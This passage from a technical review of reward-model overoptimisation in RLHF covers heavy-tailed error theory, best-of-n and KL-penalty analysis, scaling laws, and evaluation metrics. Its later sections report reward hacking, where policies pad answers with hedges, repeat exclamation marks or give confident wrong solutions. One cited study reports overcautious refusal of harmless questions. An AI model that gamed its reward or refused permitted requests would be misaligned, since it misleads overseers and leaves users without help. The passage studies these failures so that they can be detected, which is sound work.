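With proxy A, true reward peaks at eight draws, when output c wins 55% of the time. With more draws, d and e win more often, and true reward approaches 0.1, the quality of e. With proxy B, there is no initial improvement, because the mistake is already common and even a second draw makes it more common.

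The KL-penalised optimum under proxy A behaves similarly. As β falls, true reward rises to about 0.666 and then drops to 0.398 at β = 0.05. This drop depends on the size of the differences between proxy scores. If d and e scored 0.81 and 0.82, just above c, true reward at β = 0.05 would be 0.770. A loss that narrowed the gaps between the highest scores in this way would help a KL-penalised policy but not best-of-n.

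### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The examples so far have bounded rewards, or rewards that quickly become rarer as they grow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers what happens when extreme rewards are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like that of financial returns, if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. A light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, shrinks at least as fast as some exponential.

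Their main theorem assumes that the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Under that assumption, for any target reward M and any KL limit ε, however small, there is a policy with an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t. The average reward goes up by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs gains at least about t each. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those outputs became more common. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

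The next table shows this for c = 10. The chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ in the power-law case, which has a heavy tail, and e^(−x) in the exponential case, which has a light tail.

| Threshold t | Outputs above t under new policy | KL, power law | KL, exponential | Rényi divergence, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
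| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 16.1 |

Average reward rises by about 15 in every row of the power-law case and about 10 in every row of the exponential case. In the last row of the power-law case, the policy achieves this gain by moving only 0.01% of its probability. If quality is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can't improve it much, so nearly all the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart: the policy earns an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the reference policy.

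The same problem appears in the formula for the optimised policy. Its normalising sum Z is the average of exp(r / β) under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every β. Real language models have a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible outputs and their rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem still applies approximately if their highest rewards are large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern.

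The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case quality could grow too.

For light tails, they prove that limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and that the gain in reward goes to zero as the divergence does. More encouragingly, they prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. This is because, with independent errors, the multiplier exp(r / β) splits into separate factors for quality and error, so the policy shifts towards better outputs regardless of the errors, as long as Z is finite.

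Penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence can close the loophole for heavy tails. The last column of the table gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) under the new policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, but Rényi divergence averages the ratio first, so making a very rare output thousands of times more common incurs a large penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1.

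Bounding the reward also limits exploitation. Wahi shows that if the reward model's errors all lie in an interval of width M, the average error under a policy with KL divergence D from the reference policy can exceed the reference policy's average error by at most M√(D/2). With M = 2 and D = 0.02, the limit is 0.2, whereas the power-law example allowed a gain of 15 at the same divergence. Bounding has a drawback when real value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that stops distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones once a developer clips its reward.

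Neither the hinge loss nor the Bradley-Terry loss limits the rewards for outputs outside the training data. A developer who wants bounded rewards has to build the bound into the reward model or transform its scores afterwards.

### What a very high score reveals about quality

Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't help, because it keeps their order and best-of-n still selects the same output. The question for best-of-n is how likely an output with an extremely high score is to be good. Gui and colleagues answer it for the case where quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of quality.

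Suppose half the answers to a problem are right. Right answers score 1 plus an error, and wrong ones score 0 plus an error. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
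|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A wrong answer needs one more point of error than a right answer to reach the same score. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer. With Laplace errors, the extra point reduces the likelihood by the same factor at every score, so the evidence stops improving as scores rise. With Student's t errors, the extra point barely changes the likelihood at extreme scores, so the chance of a right answer falls back towards the original 50%.

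As n grows, best-of-n follows the same three patterns. Quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the reference policy's average with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found a similar split when they accepted only outputs above a rising threshold, so the danger of heavy tails does not come from the KL penalty.

The return to the average can be too slow to notice. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found clear declines for Student's t errors with up to six degrees of freedom, but none with 30, although that distribution is also heavy-tailed. A curve that is still rising at the largest n a developer has tested may still fall at a larger n.

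### What tests of real reward models found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's rewards for 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails.

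These tests measured rewards, not errors, and a few tens of thousands of samples are too few to show the shape of the tail at much rarer extremes. Light tails also don't explain why other researchers had already seen gold reward fall under optimisation, since quality should keep rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an output worse.

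Later measurements do not settle the matter. Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail of the rewards separately for 500 prompts and found a range from light to heavy. However, their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many outputs score near the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of a few outputs having enormous rewards.

Gui and colleagues tested the link between score and quality on five tasks with checkable answers. For each of 13 learned reward models, they sampled 32 responses per prompt and compared how often the top-scoring eighth were correct with the average for the prompt. The top-scoring responses were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the code-writing benchmark MBPP+. One of the six involved Starling-7B, which is from the same family as the model that Kwa and colleagues tested. On MBPP+, the response Starling-7B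 scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. The spread of the top scores predicted where such failures occurred no better than chance, which suggests that the shape of the reward distribution is a poor test by itself.

### Noisier scores for worse outputs

Quality can collapse even when every error is normal, if the scores of bad outputs are noisier than those of good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses right and wrong answers whose scores follow two different bell curves. Right answers have the higher average μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have the lower average μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

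n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If correct answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. The formula is an approximation for large n and does not give the exact peak, but it shows that a modest difference in noise can change n* greatly.

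Gui and colleagues prove that, if a reward model's error is normally distributed and its spread is greatest at one level of quality, best-of-n returns outputs of that quality as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse than picking an output at random. One of their simulated reward models failed in this way even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Exploitation doesn't require biased errors either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the average error is zero at every level of quality, but only middling outputs have noisy scores. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, because such errors are more common than excellent outputs.

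Neither loss requires the noise to be equal across outputs. A reward model is likely to be noisiest on outputs that annotators rarely compared, and the two losses behave differently on those outputs.

### A bad output that wins its only comparison

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies this with a three-armed bandit, a problem with three fixed options ("arms"), each with its own reward. Arm A is good and appears often in the comparisons, while arm C is bad and appears rarely. If A's true reward is 1, C's is 0, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, C beats A in a single comparison with probability sigmoid(−1), or about 27%.

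If C wins, a method that treats the result as reliable will favour C. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for several methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry loss but computes each output's reward from how much more likely the new policy makes it than the reference policy does. They construct cases in which, with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, the trained policy's expected reward is more than 0.15 below the best available. This bound follows if each of N comparisons includes C with probability 1/N. The probability that exactly one includes C is then at least 37%, and C wins that comparison 27% of the time, which gives a product of about 10%.

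The result holds at every strength of DPO's penalty on moving away from the reference policy. It also holds when the policy's parameters are limited to the range from 0 to 1, so the failure does not depend on rewards growing without limit. IPO, another of the methods, also fails, although it replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap. Using a loss that stops at a finite gap is therefore not enough to prevent the problem.

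A good output that is rarely compared can also lose those comparisons by chance, and Rashidinejad and Tian show that training may then make a strong initial policy worse.

A separate reward model responds to C's lucky win differently under the hinge loss than under the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose each arm has its own freely adjustable reward, A has beaten B in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and C has beaten A in their only comparison. Without regularisation, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A leads B by log 9, or about 2.2. Increasing C's lead over A always lowers the loss, so C's reward keeps rising for as long as training continues. The hinge loss sets both A's lead over B and C's lead over A to the margin, m.

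The Bradley-Terry loss gives a bigger lead to one lucky win than to 900 wins out of 1,000, while the hinge loss gives both the same lead. Best-of-n would choose C under either loss, but the size of the lead affects how often a KL-penalised policy produces C. The table shows how often that policy would do so at β = 1 if the reference policy produced C 1% of the time and A the other 99%.

| Reward of C minus reward of A | Share of C |
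|---|---|
| −1 (true difference) | 0.4% |
| 1 (hinge, m = 1) | 2.7% |
| 3 (Bradley-Terry, early) | 17% |
| 5 (Bradley-Terry, later) | 60% |
| 10 (Bradley-Terry, much later) | 99.6% |

The hinge's advantage in this table depends on β as well as m. At β = 0.1, the hinge policy would also produce C 99.6% of the time.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives some experimental support for the Bradley-Terry half of this argument. In a simulated bandit problem built to be difficult, a reward model trained by ordinary maximum likelihood overfitted over repeated passes through the data, and the resulting policy overoptimised. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the rewards did not prevent this, possibly because the rewards had no upper limit. The simulation used a single random seed.

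Regularisation can reverse the comparison between the losses. One form adds a penalty of (λ/2) × lead² to the total loss for each of the two pairs that annotators compared, A with B and C with A. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, C's lead over A is about 1.6 with λ = 0.1 and 0.40 with λ = 1. A's lead over B drops only from 2.20 to 2.17, because 1,000 comparisons outweigh the penalty. The Bradley-Terry rewards now reflect how much evidence supports each lead. The hinge with m = 1 still sets both leads to 1, so at λ = 1 it gives C more undeserved reward than the Bradley-Terry loss does.

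A reward model for language uses the same weights to score every answer, so C's score also depends on comparisons of similar text. If annotators often rejected answers like C, those comparisons can outweigh C's single win under either loss. If C is unlike anything else in the data, the network may be able to raise C's reward almost independently of other rewards, and the bandit then describes the model more closely. Reward models are also usually trained on the data only once, which limits how far the Bradley-Terry loss can push apart the scores in a single pair.

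## Measuring how far a policy can exploit a reward model

Human judgements are the natural source of gold reward, but plotting it at many levels of optimisation takes so many of them that researchers often use a large reward model in place of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this method, which has six steps:

1. Choose a strong reward model as the gold judge and leave it unchanged throughout.
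2. Sample pairs of outputs from the reference policy and mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. Train the proxy reward model on these pairs, holding some back for validation.
4. Optimise against the proxy, by best-of-n with increasing n and by reinforcement learning, saving copies of the policy along the way.
5. Score the outputs at each stage with both reward models, average over many prompts, and plot the two averages against the KL divergence from the reference policy.
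6. Find the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks. Beyond it, the policy is overoptimised.

Subtracting each reward model's average score for the reference policy makes both curves start at zero. To compare two losses, a developer can train one proxy with each loss on the same pairs and repeat steps 4 to 6. But the labels from step 2 never contradict one another, so they contain none of the disagreement that the hinge loss and the Bradley-Terry loss handle differently. The developer can add some disagreement by drawing each label at random, using the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the two gold scores.

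### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples. Best-of-n has an exact formula. Recall that best-of-n makes outputs at rank u, from 0 to 1, n × u^(n−1) times as common. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning outputs, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the winner of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

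KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 100 this is 4.605 − 0.990, or about 3.6. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. Ties lower the true divergence, and a policy that can produce only one output has a divergence of zero at every n.

| n | KL divergence | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

A researcher can use the same N outputs to calculate the expected gold reward of best-of-n sampling for any n up to N. The output with i − 1 others below it in proxy reward has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of size n with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected gold reward is the average of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

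### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold judge and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for validation. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.

In almost every setting, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

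- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets the initial rise, and β sets the later decline. This β is fitted to the data and is different from the KL penalty coefficient, also written β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The form for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

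With α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d. The slope is zero at d = 2, so gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 draws, with a gain of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million draws. For any coefficients, the peak is at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain reaches zero at four times the peak's KL divergence.

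The next table adds a reinforcement learning curve with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 = 2 and falls back to zero at log d = α/β = 3.

| KL divergence | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
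| 403 | 20.1 | – | 0 |

These invented coefficients reproduce one of the paper's findings, that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

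Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because proxies trained on fewer hardly beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons worked no better than one, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons worked much better. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

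Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. Training settled at a lower KL divergence, but at any given divergence the penalty raised proxy reward without raising gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, while the top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Checking a single prompt can therefore mislead a developer about overoptimisation.

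### The 2026 re-examination

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They predict that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use.

The paper's theory assumes that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. A policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows every gold reward. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so choosing among the relevant responses that were compared can gain at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain is at most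 the smaller of these two bounds. The paper also constructs datasets and proxies for which the gain reaches this rate up to a constant factor.

With σ = 1 and p = 1, the bound from the data is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer misses some of the possible improvement. If K is much larger, the extra optimisation can't bring a matching gain and may lead to overoptimisation.

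Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and formed 300 pairs of responses for each. They trained ten versions of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, in a single pass with the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

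They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by reweighting the stored responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty without training one. For each proxy they recorded the peak gain in gold reward, then fitted a + b × f(M) for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings. "Exact" labels always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. "Noisy" labels come from the Bradley-Terry model, and about a third differ from the exact ones.

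| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly in every setting. The fits for √(log M) and log M were much closer to each other, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the paper's tests showed no significant difference, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for both larger proxies. The R² of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract holds only for exact labels, and the range with noisy labels was about 95% to 96%.

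Under the fitted law, increasing the dataset from 600 to 10,000 comparisons gives about half of the improvement that comes from increasing it to 300,000. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues did not refit Gao and colleagues' terms for the decline in gold reward, β log d and βd, so their experiment leaves those terms untested. Their own formula levels off once K exceeds log M and doesn't describe how fast gold reward falls afterwards. Their bound agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where gold reward rises roughly with √K. They also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human preferences, and they name both as directions for future work.

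Neither experiment varied the loss. Their curves show that more data and larger reward models delay overoptimisation, so a fair comparison of losses has to keep the amount of data and the reward model size fixed.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak test

Running the whole procedure takes a lot of resources, so developers often rely instead on accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of reward differences, and random pairs rarely include the highest-scoring outputs. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark pairs can also differ substantially from the outputs of the policy being trained, which are the only outputs that reinforcement learning scores.

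Studies have found mixed results on whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark.

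*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the original RewardBench, built mostly from new prompts from real users. The reward model usually has to pick one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results and were a useful but weaker guide to reinforcement learning results. When the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models, training the policy could go much worse than the reward model's score suggested. Choosing the highest-scoring reward model is therefore reasonable for best-of-n but risky for reinforcement learning.

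Some ranking errors hardly affect training, and a few even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which outputs gain probability when a policy trains on an imperfect reward. In the simplest case, the policy gradient for each output, as described earlier, is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. An output that scores below the average therefore usually gains no probability, even if its exact score is wrong.

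Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time, with true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.31. The initial push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the mediocre answer and only 0.0069 for the excellent one. At first, training mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01 and the push on that answer becomes slightly negative. The push on the excellent answer rises to 0.0099, so the error speeds up learning even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

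Shang and colleagues also prove that, for a limited training time, errors on sufficiently rare outputs barely affect the policy. The outputs must be exponentially rarer as that time increases, so the result is consistent with the earlier examples in which a rare, overrated output took over. Best-of-n can exploit these errors without any training, because it selects an overrated output as soon as one appears among the draws.

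In Shang and colleagues' experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of the quality of trained policies. The correlation was still weak in some cases.

Another option is to test on pairs that contain known exploits, though this finds only the exploits included in the test. *HARVE* (2026) compares good responses with versions altered to exploit reward models. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, and several did worse than chance on particular exploits. One model chose the good response only 21% of the time on an exploit called hedge stripping. Larger models were not reliably better, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some much smaller ones.

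### Different scores for equally good outputs

Accuracy also leaves out pairs in which both outputs are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives such outputs different scores. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. A policy that optimised these scores at β = 1 would multiply its odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by about 66 million, and this shift would not make its answers more correct.

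The paper replaces accuracy with two measures, both using a tolerance ε:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal outputs scores more than ε above the other.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good outputs score within ε of each other.

A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still have low specificity. Suppose true quality comes in whole steps, and the reward equals true quality plus an error distributed uniformly within half a step either way. The errors are too small to reverse the order of two outputs that differ in quality, so accuracy on unequal pairs is 100%. With ε measured in steps, discriminative ability for outputs one step apart is 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% and specificity is 19%.

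Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 whose questions have several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if the difference was at most 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The last two columns show the effect of a correction they call clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, clustered |
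|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

Clustering runs the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of its internal units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses whose rewards are probably close and replaces each reward with the rank of its group. This made training about 15% slower. For GRM, it nearly doubled specificity but lowered discriminative ability by 14 points.

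To see whether a policy exploits such differences, the researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on a mixture of pairs. Most pairs compared a response that followed the prompt's instructions with one that didn't. The rest compared two equally correct responses and marked the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", as preferred. When these hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy first improved at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. The damage was smaller at 10%. Clustering the rewards limited the hedging and preserved most of the improvement.

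They also trained policies on the four reward models in the table, with and without clustering. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they found no significant losses in the other 14. In one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average score on a mathematics test was 51.6 without clustering and 33.4 with it. The drop was not statistically significant because one of the three runs had collapsed, which produced a spread of 28 points. All the experiments used the same language model and training algorithm, so clustering looks promising but needs wider testing.

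The choice of loss may affect oversensitivity, although this paper did not compare losses. When many annotators compare two equally good answers and slightly more than half prefer one, the Bradley-Terry loss gives the answers nearly equal rewards, but the hinge loss still separates them by its full margin.

### Signs of exploitation during training

A developer without a gold judge can still watch for exploitation. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, tracks the training reward, a reward-model score on held-out prompts and the average response length during reinforcement learning. A sharp rise in length is a useful warning. The held-out score is less useful for detecting exploitation if it comes from the same reward model used in training, because an exploit that works on the training prompts will usually work on others.

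Scoring the policy's outputs with a second reward model is more informative. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness began refusing harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals positively, while a held-out one scored them negatively. A person can look for outputs whose two scores differ in sign and read them.

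Different methods of judging can disagree in the same way. In experiments by Scale, an AI data company, judges using a rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without one preferred the original model. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Some exploits are obvious from the policy's outputs. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), two of four training configurations led to reward hacking, and one policy came to answer every input with repeated exclamation marks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for matching human critiques and learned to repeat the same critique. Its responses grew very long, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell. Logging each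 part of a combined reward separately shows this pattern, which the total might hide.

Other exploits look like good work. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step solution that scored higher than 99.8% of responses but had the wrong answer. Finding these exploits requires reading the highest-scoring outputs, and a language model can do some of the reading. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a language model groups of responses labelled as higher- or lower-scoring, and asks for a serious flaw that the higher-scoring ones share and the others lack. The prompt allows an empty list, which reduces the pressure to invent a flaw.

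A developer who tracks only one trait may miss exploitation after starting to correct that trait. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that reducing one bias, such as a preference for length, can lead the policy to exploit a correlated bias instead. Response length would then look normal while exploitation continued.

### Weaknesses of a learned gold judge

The gold judge is itself a reward model and makes errors. Errors that it shares with the proxy are the most serious, because they raise both curves and look like real improvement. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality and error, the best of 100 outputs gained 1.77 points from quality and 1.77 from error. If the gold judge shared half of the error's variance, its score would rise by 2.66 points, 1.77 from quality and 0.89 from shared error, overstating the true gain by half.

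Gao and colleagues acknowledge that different reward models' scores are substantially correlated, so results with a synthetic gold judge may not carry over to people. A gold judge from a different model family, trained on different preference data, would probably share fewer errors with the proxy. *HARVE* found at least one weak category in all eight reward models it tested, which suggests checking the gold judge for blind spots before using it.

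Researchers usually choose a gold judge much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The imitation is incomplete because a larger network still gives every output a single consistent score, whereas people disagree and sometimes have cyclic preferences.

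A gold judge trained on human judgements also can't reveal mistakes in those judgements. If annotators preferred answers that merely looked thorough, the judge will reward such answers too, and a policy that learns to look thorough will appear to improve. People could test the judge where its errors matter most by comparing outputs from the reference policy, the checkpoint with the highest measured score and the end of training. This would require much less labelling than covering every checkpoint on the curve.

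## Comparing losses on published results

Published comparisons of losses often report only the share of test pairs that each reward model ranks correctly, without measuring exploitation. Others include policy training, but with methods that don't optimize the policy against a separate reward model.

### Eight losses on the same preference pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained the language model Gemma-2-27B as a reward model with each of eight losses, using about 80,000 preference pairs. They measured accuracy on the original RewardBench, which their Bradley-Terry model led in October 2024. In the table, d is the preferred output's reward minus the rejected output's, and the last five columns are percentages.

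| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log sigmoid(d) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | −log sigmoid(d / T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | Bradley-Terry × (1 − sigmoid(d))^γ | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | Bradley-Terry × (1 − 2 max(sigmoid(d) − 0.5, 0))^γ | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
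| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − sigmoid(d)^(1−t)) / (1 − t), with t < 0 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | (d − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate cross-entropy | −log sigmoid(r(preferred)) − log(1 − sigmoid(r(rejected))) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The separate cross-entropy loss is the only one that depends on more than d. It pushes every preferred output's reward up and every rejected output's reward down, regardless of the other output's reward. Suppose two good answers are correctly ranked, with rewards of 3 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127, the same as for rewards of 1 and −1. The separate cross-entropy loss is 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second, so minimizing it lowers the weaker answer's reward even though that answer is good. Preference pairs don't show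 whether each answer is good on its own, which probably explains this loss's score of 74.9 on Chat. It did best on Safety, where many training pairs contain a refusal and a harmful answer, and an absolute judgement makes more sense.

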